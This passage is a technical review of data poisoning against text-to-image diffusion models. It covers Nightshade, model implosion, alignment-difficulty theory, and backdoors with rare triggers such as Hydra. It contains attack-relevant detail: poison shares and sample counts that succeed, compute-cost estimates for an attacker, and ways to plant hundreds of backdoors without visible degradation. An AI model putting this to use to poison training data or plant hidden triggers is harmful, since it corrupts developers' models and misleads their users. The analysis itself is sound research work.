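For a planted trigger, the size of the dataset may matter less than how many times the model trains on poisoned samples. Braun and colleagues varied both the poison share and the length of training for "freedom" on Liquid. Each step used one sample, so multiplying the share by the number of steps gives roughly how many times the model trained on poison. That calculation isn't in the paper.

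| Poison share | Training steps | Uses of poison samples | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 20 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 | 37% |
| 1% | 20,000 | 200 | 45% |
| 1% | 50,000 | 500 | 57% |
| 5% | 10,000 | 500 | 62% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 500 | 49% |
| 5% | 20,000 | 1,000 | 72% |
| 10% | 20,000 | 2,000 | 86% |

With 500 uses, success stayed between 49% and 62% even though the share varied tenfold. This resembles Souly and colleagues' result on language models. If it holds at larger scales, an attacker would need only slightly less poisoned data for a small dataset than for a large one when the trigger is rare, but the difference would be greater when the target is a common word. None of these studies poisoned a pre-training run, so neither prediction has been tested directly.

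A small preference dataset can also be harder to poison than a scraped one. Few people can submit pairs to a rating project, whereas anyone can post a picture that a scraper might collect, and a developer can inspect 10,000 samples far more easily than 600 million. A high poison share isn't enough either. In the LoRA experiments, attacks that relied on ordinary training almost always failed, even when 20% or 30% of the data was poisoned. LoRA's small matrices can't fully explain these failures, because Braun and colleagues also used LoRA and succeeded with a 1% share. They had larger models, 100 poisoned pairs instead of ten, and 50,000 training steps. PoisonLoRA needed fewer than 20 generated pictures because the attacker controlled the training.

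## What happens when many concepts are poisoned at once

Poisoning a single concept leaves most of a generator working normally. But when Shan and colleagues poisoned hundreds of unrelated concepts in one model, it also failed on prompts for concepts they had not poisoned. Ding and colleagues later studied this failure and named it model implosion. In the main experiments, each attacked concept had only 40 to 120 poison samples, but together they often made up a large part of the training data.

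### The first experiments

Shan and colleagues picked nouns at random from the training data and added 100 Nightshade samples for each. They gave every poisoned model 20,000 captions from MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and scored the resulting pictures. The table gives poisoned pairs as a share of all pairs, clean and poisoned. Each row lists two possible shares for SDXL because its clean update set may have had either 100,000 or 50,000 pairs.

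| Model | Concepts poisoned | Poison samples | Poison share | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, updated | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| SDXL, updated | 100 | 10,000 | 9% or 17% | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| SDXL, updated | 250 | 25,000 | 20% or 33% | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| SDXL, updated | 500 | 50,000 | 33% or 50% | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| From scratch, 1 million pairs | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| From scratch, 1 million pairs | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.29 | 22.5 |
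| From scratch, 1 million pairs | 250 | 25,000 | 2.4% | 0.27 | 29.3 |
| From scratch, 1 million pairs | 500 | 50,000 | 4.8% | 0.24 | 36.1 |
| From scratch, 1 million pairs | 1,000 | 100,000 | 9.1% | 0.22 | 44.2 |
| AttnGAN, a generator from 2017 | – | – | – | 0.26 | 35.5 |
| Random noise | – | – | – | 0.20 | 49.4 |

Pictures of pure noise score 0.20. Poisoning 500 concepts lowered SDXL's score from 0.33 to 0.21, which removed more than 90% of the gap between SDXL and noise. Poisoning 250 concepts removed about 70% of the gap and already left SDXL with a worse score than AttnGAN.

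The FID figures should be treated with more caution, because 49.4 seems too low for pure noise. In the experiments that made Stable Diffusion 2 produce hateful memes, FID reached 160.3 for a model that had learned to draw a meme. FID values from different set-ups aren't directly comparable, but this gap is large enough that the CLIP scores are safer to rely on.

The paper also shows SDXL's pictures for three prompts that no attack had targeted: "a person", "a painting" and "seashell". The pictures became noticeably worse with 250 poisoned concepts and looked like random noise with 500 to 1,000. "Seashell" is the most informative of the three because its text vector is far from those of most other concepts, so damage is less likely to have spread to it from a related word.

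For most words, though, ordinary bleed-through may explain much of the damage. In Shan and colleagues' earlier test on about 2,000 concepts, each poisoned concept had about 70 others close enough to suffer some harm. At that rate, poisoning 100 random concepts would put an average word within range of three or four of them, and poisoning 250 would put it within range of about nine. This estimate isn't in the paper, and it wrongly assumes that words are evenly spread. But it suggests that hundreds of separate attacks could affect nearly the whole vocabulary without any new kind of failure.

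The from-scratch model needed twice as many poisoned concepts as SDXL before its CLIP score fell to 0.24. But poisoned samples made up only about 5% of its training data at that point, compared with 20% or 33% for SDXL, probably because it had no earlier training for the poison to overcome.

### Testing unpoisoned concepts separately

Some of the MSCOCO captions presumably contained poisoned words, so Shan and colleagues' overall scores mix poisoned and unpoisoned concepts. Ding and colleagues tested the two groups separately. They took the 500 most frequent nouns in LAION-Aesthetics, excluding generic ones such as "photo", and poisoned 100, 250 or all 500 of them, each with a random destination concept. They also tested another 500 common nouns that they never poisoned.

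In the main runs, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs, including 40 poison samples for each attacked concept. The total was fixed, so adding poison meant using fewer clean pairs. For the dirty-label version, they generated pictures of the destination concept with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and paired each with a real caption about the attacked concept. For the clean-label version, they used the public Nightshade code to alter real pictures of the attacked concept.

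They then generated five pictures for each of the 1,000 nouns and applied two tests. A picture counted as matching its prompt if its CLIP score was above 0.236, a cutoff that 90% of the clean model's pictures passed. It counted as looking good enough if a program that predicts visual appeal rated it above 6.5. The table shows the share of pictures that passed both tests, which Ding and colleagues call the model's utility. They left out FID because other researchers had found it a poor measure of how good generated pictures look.

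| Model and type of poison | No poison | 100 concepts (8% poison) | 250 concepts (20% poison) | 500 concepts (40% poison) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, dirty-label | 88.4% | 57.6% | 41.6% | 35.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, clean-label | 88.4% | 66.3% | 55.2% | 47.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, dirty-label | 89.1% | 18.1% | 17.0% | 11.6% |
| SDXL, dirty-label | 87.7% | 49.5% | 45.6% | 38.4% |
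| From scratch, dirty-label | 72.8% | 52.2% | 46.8% | 47.8% |

The paper gives two different poison counts for the from-scratch runs, so the last row shows the more likely of the two possible sets of poison percentages.

Ding and colleagues describe 40 samples per concept as a very weak attack, since they make up only 0.08% of the fine-tuning data. But attacking 100 concepts this way takes 4,000 samples, or 8% of the data, and attacking 500 takes 20,000, or 40%. The runs with 250 and 500 concepts reach or exceed the 20% threshold from older work on classifiers, so they don't show that a small amount of poison can ruin a whole generator.

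The run that poisoned 100 concepts is stronger evidence. After the dirty-label attack poisoned 8% of the data, more than 40% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed at least one test, compared with fewer than 12% from the clean model.

In every row, the first 100 poisoned concepts reduced utility by more than the next 400 did. These results show no threshold at which the model suddenly fails, although the name "implosion" suggests one. There may be a sharp drop somewhere below 100 concepts, but the published results include nothing between one poisoned concept and 100.

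### Attacked and unattacked concepts fail together

The next table shows how often pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 matched their prompts. The first row comes from the extended version of the paper, in which Ding and colleagues averaged results from five models, each with one poisoned concept.

| Poison | Concepts poisoned | Poison share | Match on attacked concepts | Match on unattacked concepts |
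|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concept | 1 | 1% | 11.6% | 83.2% |
| Dirty-label | 100 | 8% | 63.8% | 65.6% |
| Dirty-label | 250 | 20% | 42.7% | 43.5% |
| Dirty-label | 500 | 40% | 37.4% | 34.0% |
| Clean-label | 100 | 8% | 81.0% | 71.7% |
| Clean-label | 250 | 20% | 60.4% | 62.5% |
| Clean-label | 500 | 40% | 58.4% | 54.8% |

A successful attack on one concept is quite different from implosion. When all the poison targeted a single concept, the model almost always drew the wrong thing for it, but 92% of those pictures still passed the visual appeal test. The model had learned a clear but wrong meaning for the word and kept most of its other abilities.

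With 40 poison samples per concept, the attacks mostly failed to give individual words new meanings. The model drew attacked concepts about as well as unattacked ones, but the combined poison damaged its response to words in general. In an imploded model, plots of attention to individual words look like scattered noise and no longer outline any object, even for "seashell" and "balloon", which nobody had attacked.

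Ding and colleagues chose those two words because they were more than 4.8 from every poisoned concept in the text encoder's space. This doesn't fully rule out bleed-through, which Shan and colleagues measured at distances of up to 9.0. About a fifth of the 500 nouns that Ding and colleagues never poisoned also had a synonym among the nouns they could attack. A stricter test would report results only for words more than 9.0 from every poisoned concept, though poisoning hundreds of concepts might leave too few such words.

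In the clean-label run with 100 concepts, pictures of the attacked concepts unexpectedly matched their prompts more often than pictures of the unattacked ones (81.0% versus 71.7%). One possible reason is that all the attacked nouns came from the more common half of the list, and a model may draw common objects more reliably. Another is that each clean-label sample is still a picture of the right object with the right caption, so if the alteration only partly disguised the object from the image encoder, 40 extra pictures of it might have helped the model draw it. The advantage disappeared at 250 concepts, and with only one model for each setting, it could also be partly chance.

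The clean-label poison harmed unattacked concepts without making the attacked ones worse than the rest, so the planted associations may not be the only cause of the damage. The alterations themselves could also teach the model to draw unnatural details. Training on pictures with equally large alterations that don't change which concept the encoder detects would test this.

Poisoning less common words does nearly as much damage as poisoning the most common ones. Ding and colleagues repeated the dirty-label attack with 500 nouns ranked between about 1,500 and 2,000 in frequency, again with 40% of the data poisoned. Utility on 500 unattacked nouns was 39.2%, compared with 37.5% when they poisoned the 500 most common nouns. The damage also extends to prompts with two objects, such as a book under a clock. In the imploded model, the attention plots for the two words looked alike, so the model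 apparently no longer linked each word to its own part of the picture.

### Results that vary between models

Stable Diffusion 2.1 had by far the lowest utility, but it failed differently, mostly on visual appeal. With 100 concepts poisoned, 85.4% of its pictures still passed the CLIP test, compared with 91.2% for the clean model, but only 28.8% passed the test of visual appeal, down from 95.0%. Many of the pictures were a single block of color.

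A block of color doesn't match a prompt for a lion, so many useless pictures evidently passed the CLIP test. Ding and colleagues show examples in their appendix, and for this reason they count a picture as useful only if it passes both tests. About 67% of the pictures in this run passed the CLIP test but failed the other. The prompt-matching score therefore overstates how well Stable Diffusion 2.1 survived, and the utility score combines two different problems.

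Ding and colleagues suspect the cause is the autoencoder's decoder, which the developers had retrained on high-quality images since version 1.5. If the denoising network produces a latent unlike any in the decoder's training data, the decoder may be unable to turn it into a coherent image. They didn't test this by swapping decoders, which would be a simple check. Other differences between the two versions could also be the cause.

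They also report that SDXL breaks down faster than Stable Diffusion 1.5. With 100 concepts poisoned, SDXL's utility was lower, at 49.5% compared with 57.6%, but it did slightly better with 250 and 500. The table gives little reason to think either model is generally more resistant.

Ding and colleagues trained their from-scratch models on 150,000 pairs, far fewer than the 1 million in the Nightshade paper. Even the clean model was weak, matching its prompts only 76.2% of the time. Utility fell from 72.8% to 52.2% with 100 poisoned concepts and to 46.8% with 250, but doubling the number to 500 did not make the model measurably worse (47.8%).

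Prompt matching fell slightly, from 54.0% with 100 poisoned concepts to 51.8% with 500, but visual appeal rose from 69.3% to 77.2%, which kept utility up. The dirty-label poison may explain the rise in visual appeal. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated the poison images from plain prompts, so as the poison increased, the new model trained on more pictures of clear, well-composed objects with the wrong captions.

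The amount of poison in these runs is uncertain. One passage gives 40 samples per concept, which would make up 2.7%, 6.7% and 13.3% of the 150,000 pairs. Another gives 0.0008 times the size of the training set, which would be 120 samples per concept, or 8%, 20% and 40% of the pairs.

The second version is probably right. Ding and colleagues calculated the average distance between picture and caption for each training set. When they poisoned 500 concepts, that average rose from about 0.51 to 0.703 in both the fine-tuning and from-scratch sets. Mislabeled pairs cause most of the rise, so a third as much poison should have raised the average only to about 0.58. They also attribute the close match between the two sets to their equal poison ratios.

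### Two smaller datasets

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labeled pictures that researchers normally use for classifiers. Ding and colleagues trained models from scratch on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, and added 3,000 mislabeled pictures to each attacked class. For ImageNet, they trained a clean generator on all 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 labeled pictures, 50 from each of 100 classes. If a class was under attack, all 50 of its pictures were mislabeled. They used a classifier to check whether each generated picture showed the right class.

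| Dataset | Classes poisoned | Poison samples | Poison share | Correct on unattacked classes | Correct on attacked classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 96.4% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 6,000 | 10.7% | 62.0% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 12,000 | 19.4% | 67.9% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 18,000 | 26.5% | 68.0% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 24,000 | 32.4% | 87.4% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 30,000 | 37.5% | – | 43.4% |
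| ImageNet | 0 | 0 | 0% | 73.5% | – |
| ImageNet | 10 | 500 | 10% | 72.4% | 1.3% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 2,500 | 50% | 56.7% | 0.2% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 5,000 | 100% | 19.0% | 0.0% |

The CIFAR-10 models didn't implode. With eight of the ten classes poisoned, the model still generated correct images of the other two 87.4% of the time. Ding and colleagues suggest that a model can learn ten simple links between labels and pictures even when many labels are wrong.

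That doesn't explain the first poisoned run, in which accuracy on unattacked classes fell from 96.4% to 62.0% while attacked classes scored 80.3%. Ding and colleagues note that results for individual CIFAR-10 classes can be volatile. With so few classes, the average also depends heavily on which ones remain unattacked. Several runs attacking different classes would show whether the poison caused the fall.

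On ImageNet, the model with 100 poisoned classes did implode, but every pair in its fine-tuning data was mislabeled. The unattacked classes in that row are the 900 that don't appear in the fine-tuning data. The run therefore shows what happens when someone continues training a good model on only wrong labels, and an outsider could not come close to doing this to a web dataset. When half the pairs were mislabeled, the model still drew more than half of its pictures of unattacked classes correctly.

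The row with ten poisoned classes is the most realistic case in the table. Attacks on those classes succeeded nearly every time, while accuracy on the other classes fell by only about one percentage point.

### The number of concepts or the amount of poison?

Ding and colleagues present the number of poisoned concepts as the main cause of implosion, which they link to the growing difficulty of learning so many conflicting associations. But within each series, adding concepts also adds poison. Neither the main results nor the appendix experiments vary the number of concepts while keeping the total amount of poison fixed. The same is true of the Nightshade paper, which used 100 poison samples for every attacked concept.

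Comparing runs with a similar total share is a rough way to separate the two. The table lists the ones closest to 10%.

| Run | Concepts poisoned | Poison share | Result without poison | Result with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 2 | 10.7% | 96.4% correct on unattacked classes | 62.0% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | 10 | 10% | 73.5% correct on unattacked classes | 72.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, dirty-label | 100 | 8% | 90.0% match | 65.6% match on unattacked concepts |
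| SDXL, Nightshade | 100 | 9% or 17% | CLIP score 0.33 | 0.27 |
| From scratch, Nightshade | 1,000 | 9.1% | CLIP score 0.31 | 0.22 |

Except on CIFAR-10, attacking more concepts does more damage. Poisoning ten ImageNet classes did almost no harm to the others, while poisoning 100 nouns did a great deal of harm with a slightly lower share of poisoned data. The experiments with poisoned captioning models support the same conclusion. Although the 25 attacked concepts made up 25% of the data, the published SDXL examples often clearly showed the destination concept instead of noise.

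The CIFAR-10 result doesn't fit this pattern, and the other runs differ in their models, data and tests. Example pictures are also weaker evidence than a score for unattacked prompts. The comparison is enough to make it plausible that the number of concepts has an effect of its own, but not enough to estimate how large that effect is.

A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether the damage depends on the number of poisoned concepts or the total number of poison samples. Researchers could fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs with 4,000 poison samples each time, dividing those samples among one, ten, 100 or 500 concepts. Each concept would then have 4,000, 400, 40 or eight samples. Damage to unattacked nouns should be greatest in the 500-concept run if the number of concepts matters, and similar in all four runs if the total matters. A fifth run with 4,000 altered but harmless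 pictures would show how much of the damage comes from the alterations.

An attacker would need far more pictures to poison a similar share of a pre-training set than of a small update. In an update of 50,000 pairs, an 8% share is 4,000 pictures, which one graphics card could produce in about four days at Nightshade's 94 seconds per picture. The from-scratch model in the Nightshade paper had one poison sample for every 20 clean pairs when its CLIP score reached 0.24. The same ratio in a pre-training set of 600 million pairs would require 30 million poison pictures, or about 780,000 hours of computing on the same card.

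Scaling the attack by concept gives a similar figure. In the earlier experiments on the from-scratch model, an average concept had 2,260 related clean pictures, so 100 samples equaled about 4.4% of them. For concepts with an average of 986,000 related pictures, 4.4% would be about 44,000 samples each, or roughly 22 million for 500 concepts. The true number could be lower, because random nouns are probably rarer than the concepts in those experiments. Neither calculation is in the papers, and both extend a small experiment by a factor of 600. But they suggest that one outsider could spoil a single word much more easily than break a large model during pre-training.

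### Tests by another group and on newer designs

A group outside the University of Chicago tested Nightshade on up to 500 concepts for *Awakening the Hydra*, a 2026 study of several attackers modifying the same public model. Eight attackers took turns fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5, each with a different part of the concept list. The table shows the results on LAION prompts meant to produce normal pictures.

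| Concepts attacked with Nightshade | Correct by human raters | Correct by CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95.9% | 18.7 |
| 50 | 83.2% | 80.8% | 22.1 |
| 150 | 75.5% | 74.2% | 21.3 |
| 250 | 74.7% | 75.6% | 20.2 |
| 500 | 59.1% | 56.7% | 21.6 |

The loss of accuracy supports the earlier finding that many attacks on one model do general harm. But FID rose by only about three points, whereas it more than tripled for SDXL in the Nightshade paper. The poisoned models here drew the wrong things more often, but apparently didn't produce the random noise that Shan and colleagues described.

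This is only a loose replication. The experimental details don't include the number of poison samples, so the poison share is unknown, and each attacker controlled a whole round of fine-tuning. The normal prompts also seem to include attacked words without the secret trigger that the study's other attacks use. One example is "a photo of sunglass", where "sunglass" was under attack. Lower accuracy on such prompts could just mean that Nightshade worked as intended on the attacked words.

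Some of the numbers may also be copying errors. Nightshade and another attack, BAGM, have the same FID on LAION at both 150 and 500 concepts, and the same CLIP accuracy on MSCOCO at both 250 and 500. A third attack has identical results on all three datasets.

The study's own attack, Hydra, planted 500 backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the model still produced correct pictures for 93.4% of normal prompts, with an FID of 20.1. Each backdoor redirects one concept only when the prompt contains a rare trigger word, and training includes examples of normal output without the trigger. A generator can therefore hold hundreds of planted associations without failing if the attacker controls training and keeps them separate from ordinary words. Ordinary data poisoning lacks this protection because the clean and poisoned pictures give the model conflicting examples of the same words.

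Evidence on newer designs is limited. *Awakening the Hydra* includes Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion transformer, but tests it only with Hydra, which its developers built to avoid implosion. The captioning experiments poisoned 25 concepts at once in FLUX, and the attacks succeeded 99% of the time, but that figure covers only the attacked concepts. All the models that imploded in the two Chicago papers use a U-Net with cross-attention. A diffusion transformer might fail the same way, since the contradictory pairs would be just as hard to reconcile, but it may withstand a quite different number of poisoned concepts and a quite different poison share.

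### How implosion differs from model collapse

Model collapse also makes a generator worse at everything, but it needs no attacker or wrong captions. It happens when developers train each new model on pictures generated by the previous one. *Model Collapse* (2026), an essay on AI art, dates discussion of the problem to 2023 and notes that people have seen it mainly in experiments.

When image generators are trained on pictures from earlier models, they gradually lose rare subjects and keep common ones, so their pictures become less varied. If a rare breed of dog appears in one of every 1,000 pictures a model generates, a new training set of 1,000 of its pictures has a 37% chance of containing none. If the breed is missing, the next model can't learn it from that set, and later models can't recover it from one another's pictures.

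Ding and colleagues describe the best-known result, in which Shumailov and colleagues found that a model trained repeatedly on its own output eventually settles on an inaccurate representation of the original data. This took many rounds of training, in some cases hundreds, whereas implosion takes one round on data that includes poison.

Feedback between two models can speed up collapse. *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (2025) analyzes a text model and an image model that learn from each other's output. The text model can lose variety very slowly if the image model stays fixed, but if the image model also keeps learning, its own variety shrinks quickly, which makes the text model collapse faster.

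In the extreme case, the model trains only on its own output. Keeping real pictures in each round should slow or prevent the loss, because they still supply the rare breeds and unusual scenes that the generated pictures leave out. Clean pictures offer less protection against implosion. Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost about a third of its utility in the run with 100 poisoned concepts, even though 92% of the fine-tuning pairs were clean.

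The two problems could overlap in Ding and colleagues' dirty-label runs, because all the poison pictures came from another generator. With 500 concepts attacked, 40% of the fine-tuning data was generated. But generated pictures can't fully explain implosion, since the clean-label poison, which consisted of altered real pictures, also damaged the model. Adding the same generated pictures with correct captions would show how much of the dirty-label damage came from the wrong captions alone.

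## The alignment-difficulty explanation of whole-model failure

When Shan and colleagues saw generators fail on words that nobody had attacked, they suggested two possible causes and left the question to later research. One was that each attack also degrades coarse visual features that many concepts share. A dog and an armchair both need a plausible outline, surface and shadow, so hundreds of small attacks might add up to damage everywhere. The other was that large numbers of mismatched text-image pairs make it harder for the model to learn how text relates to pictures, which corrupts the cross-attention layers.

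Ding and colleagues developed the second idea into a mathematical model. The model centers on alignment difficulty (AD), a score that estimates how hard it is to learn the links in a set of training data. AD can be calculated from the data alone, without a trained generator.

### Two graphs and a score

Ding and colleagues model text and pictures as two graphs, or networks of points. Each point is the code of a caption in one graph and of a picture in the other, and lines within each graph show how similar its points are. Cross-attention must learn to map any caption's point to a suitable picture's point, with the training pairs as examples of correct matches. This is a large simplification, since real cross-attention runs in many layers and at every denoising step. The researchers chose it because those details vary between models and are hard to analyze.

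Two kinds of clue can guide the matching. One is a rough prior sense of which pictures suit which words, so that a picture of a bird starts out closer to "bird" than to "chandelier". The other is the arrangement of each graph, because similar pictures should have similar captions. AD measures how far the training data depart from both:

$$\mathrm{AD}=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i D_{\text{img:txt}}(x_i,y_i)+\frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\big|D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k)-D_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\big|$$

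Here $N$ is the number of training pairs, $x_i$ is a picture and $y_i$ is its caption. The first sum, divided by $N$, is the average mismatch between each picture and its own caption. The second compares the distance between two pictures with the distance between their captions, for every pair of samples. A picture of a chandelier captioned "bird" can raise both terms, because it doesn't match its caption and is far from the other pictures captioned "bird".

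The distances $D$ are cosine distances between CLIP vectors, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Ding and colleagues set the weight $\alpha$ at 0.8, which had worked best in earlier research on matching graphs, and reached the same conclusions with 0.5.

In the clean data for fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average mismatch is 0.514 and the unweighted structure term is 0.149, so AD is 0.8 × 0.514 + 0.2 × 0.149 = 0.441. When a dirty-label attack poisons 500 concepts, the mismatch rises to 0.703 and the structure term falls to 0.144, which gives an AD of 0.592.

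These figures describe only the fine-tuning data. A pretrained model also keeps much of what it learned before, so Ding and colleagues estimate the overall difficulty as a weighted average of the ADs of the old and new data. They don't estimate the weights, so for a pretrained model the score can show whether one update is harder to learn than another, but not how hard the whole task is.

### What the proof covers

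Ding and colleagues prove that, for some arrangement of the poison, alignment difficulty (AD) increases as the attacker poisons more concepts. The theorem applies to a simplified case in which different concepts are completely separate, both as text and as pictures. It doesn't cover every arrangement of the poison or what a generator will draw.

The proof, in the extended version of the paper by Ding and colleagues, replaces every distance with 0 or 1. A correct pair has a mismatch of 0 and a poisoned pair has a mismatch of 1. Two pictures, or two captions, are at distance 0 if they belong to the same concept and 1 if they don't. Clean data then have an AD of exactly 0.

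Suppose each concept has $n$ samples, and the attacker replaces $m$ of them in each of $C_P$ concepts, using a different destination for each. Every poisoned picture now conflicts with the remaining clean pictures of the attacked concept, because they share a caption but look different. It also conflicts with the clean pictures of the destination concept, which look the same but have different captions. Adding up these conflicts gives

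$$\mathrm{AD}\;\ge\;\alpha\,\frac{m\,C_P}{N}+4(1-\alpha)\,\frac{m(n-m)}{N^2}\,C_P$$

Both terms grow with $C_P$, which completes the proof.

However, $mC_P/N$ is the poison share, and the second term is tiny. With 50,000 pairs divided equally among 1,000 concepts, and 40 poison samples in each of 500 concepts, the first term is 0.32 and the second is 0.000064. If the attacker spreads the same 20,000 samples over all 1,000 concepts, with 20 in each, the bound rises only from 0.32006 to 0.32019. This example isn't in the paper, but it follows from the formula. In the theorem, then, poisoning more concepts raises AD almost entirely because it adds more poison.

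### What remains a conjecture

The first of two conjectures connecting AD to a generator's behavior concerns an attack on a single concept. If 1% of the data is poisoned, the mismatch term can raise AD by at most about 0.008, so the data remain about as easy to learn as before. The model should learn the false link as readily as a true one, without affecting other words. In the test with one poisoned concept and a 1% poison share, AD was 0.444, compared with 0.441 for clean data, and the attacked word took on a clear new meaning.

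The second conjecture is about implosion. As the attacker poisons more concepts, their captions and pictures become tangled with those of other concepts, attacked or not. Ding and colleagues suggest that beyond some level of AD, no practical model can learn all these links, so the model connects each caption to a weighted average of the conflicting pictures. The average of a bird, a chandelier and a bicycle may be a latent that matches no recognizable picture.

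A diffusion model that has properly learned a half-and-half mixture of birds and chandeliers should draw a bird on some attempts and a chandelier on others. Averaging the two is still plausible because the denoising network trains on squared error. If a very noisy latent could have come from either object, the prediction with the lowest expected error lies between them. But the model generates a picture in many steps, and a slight early shift toward one object grows in later steps. The pictures would become meaningless only if something stopped the model from keeping the two objects apart.

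*Awakening the Hydra* attributes implosion to contradictory training signals that build up in the same cross-attention layers. This is close to the account by Ding and colleagues, but it treats contradiction as more important than the number of poisoned concepts. A simple limit on the number of links is unlikely to be the cause, since Hydra's 500 backdoors left the outputs for ordinary prompts largely intact.

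### Attention maps that turn to noise

The main visual evidence for the second conjecture is the scattered noise in an imploded model's cross-attention maps. Ding and colleagues also saw this noise after training from scratch, both for "apple", which they had poisoned to look like a hat, and for "turtle", which they hadn't poisoned. But when they poisoned only "fish", the map for "bird" still outlined a bird.

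The theory predicts a scattered attention map because cross-attention that has connected a word to many incompatible pictures has no single region to highlight. But other faults could produce the same map. The map shows where attention falls while the model draws one particular picture, and if that picture contains no object, attention has no outline to follow. Damage to the layers that form shapes would therefore probably make the maps look equally noisy.

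Researchers could help locate the damage by copying the cross-attention weights from a clean model into an imploded one that started from the same base model. If the imploded model then followed prompts again, the damage would lie mainly in those weights. If it didn't, the rest of the network would also have changed too much to work with the clean weights.

### Does AD predict the damage?

Ding and colleagues report a strong correlation between alignment difficulty (AD) and the performance of the trained models. The table lists AD and utility for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Utility is the share of pictures that passed both the prompt-matching and visual appeal tests.

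| Poison | Concepts poisoned | Poison share | Average mismatch | Structure term | AD | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0.514 | 0.149 | 0.441 | 88.4% |
| Dirty-label | 100 | 8% | 0.551 | 0.148 | 0.470 | 57.6% |
| Dirty-label | 250 | 20% | 0.608 | 0.146 | 0.515 | 41.6% |
| Dirty-label | 500 | 40% | 0.703 | 0.144 | 0.592 | 35.6% |
| Clean-label | 100 | 8% | 0.520 | 0.148 | 0.446 | 66.3% |
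| Clean-label | 250 | 20% | 0.531 | 0.145 | 0.453 | 55.2% |
| Clean-label | 500 | 40% | 0.547 | 0.137 | 0.465 | 47.3% |

For dirty-label poison, AD rises almost linearly with the poison share, and the number of concepts attacked barely affects it. Working backward from the table, a mislabeled pair has an average mismatch of about 0.99, compared with 0.514 for a clean pair. Averaging these two values, weighted by the poison share, reproduces all the dirty-label mismatch figures to within 0.001. AD rises by about 0.0036 to 0.0038 for each percentage point of poison when the attack covers 100 to 500 concepts, and by about 0.0034 when it covers only one.

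On CIFAR-10, the mismatch term is by definition the fraction of wrong labels, because Ding and colleagues gave each correct label a mismatch of 0 and each wrong label a mismatch of 1, then took the average. With two classes poisoned, 6,000 of the 56,000 pictures are mislabeled, so the term is 0.107. It will therefore correlate with damage in any series of experiments where more poison does more damage, whether or not the graph model is right.

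The structure term should be the better test of the theory, because it is the part of AD that compares samples with one another and could detect tangled concepts. But it falls in both the dirty-label and clean-label series, whereas it rises in the simplified proof. Ding and colleagues suggest that attacks with random destinations partly cancel out, and that the structure of real data is already complicated. Both explanations are reasonable, but they mean that the measured AD provides no evidence of growing entanglement.

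AD does reflect one difference that the poison share doesn't. At each number of poisoned concepts, clean-label data have a lower AD than dirty-label data and do less damage. But AD doesn't predict the amount of damage. Clean-label poison with an AD of 0.465 left utility at 47.3%, while dirty-label poison with a slightly higher AD of 0.470 left it at 57.6%. Relative to the rise in AD, 100 clean-label attacks did roughly four times as much damage as 100 dirty-label ones.

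This probably happens because AD uses CLIP, which Nightshade's alterations barely affect, while the generator learns from the image encoder that those alterations target. Calculating AD with the attacker's target image instead would raise the score to about the dirty-label level. But clean-label poison did less damage than dirty-label poison, so the true difficulty probably lies between the two scores.

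The same training data can also harm different models by very different amounts. AD doesn't depend on the generator, yet the data with an AD of 0.470 left utility at 57.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and only 18.1% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Ding and colleagues warn against comparing AD scores between datasets. On ImageNet, poisoning ten classes raised AD by 0.043 but lowered accuracy on unattacked classes by only about one percentage point. A smaller rise of 0.029 reduced the number of useful pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 by a third.

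The theory also doesn't predict the alignment difficulty (AD) at which a model will implode. Ding and colleagues say this depends on the model's design and on how it encodes text and pictures. The first 100 dirty-label concepts did most of the damage, whereas a capacity limit would suggest little damage at first and then a sharp drop. Any threshold for Stable Diffusion 1.5 therefore probably lies below an AD of 0.470.

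### Other explanations

Shan and colleagues' first guess, that shared features are damaged, has some indirect support. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) tested whether bad captions affect a generator's internal picture features as well as its response to words. The researchers trained a simple CIFAR-10 classifier on features from the middle of the network. Its accuracy was 82.2% for a generator trained on the original captions and 89.5% for one trained on captions from a dedicated captioning model. Adding the study's own training method raised it to 94.7%.

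Wrong captions can therefore weaken features that a model uses for many objects. But the study examined ordinary captioning errors, and none of its models imploded. Running the same classifier test on a series of poisoned models would show whether their features deteriorate as they lose the ability to draw what unattacked words describe.

An even simpler test would be to give the imploded model an empty prompt. Stable Diffusion also learns to generate pictures without a caption, so if the resulting pictures were coherent, the model would have kept most of its visual features. If they were also noise, the damage would go beyond the links between words and pictures.

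The empty prompt matters for another reason. At each step, the generator predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, give the usual formula:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(\varnothing)+s\,\big(\epsilon(y)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\big)$$

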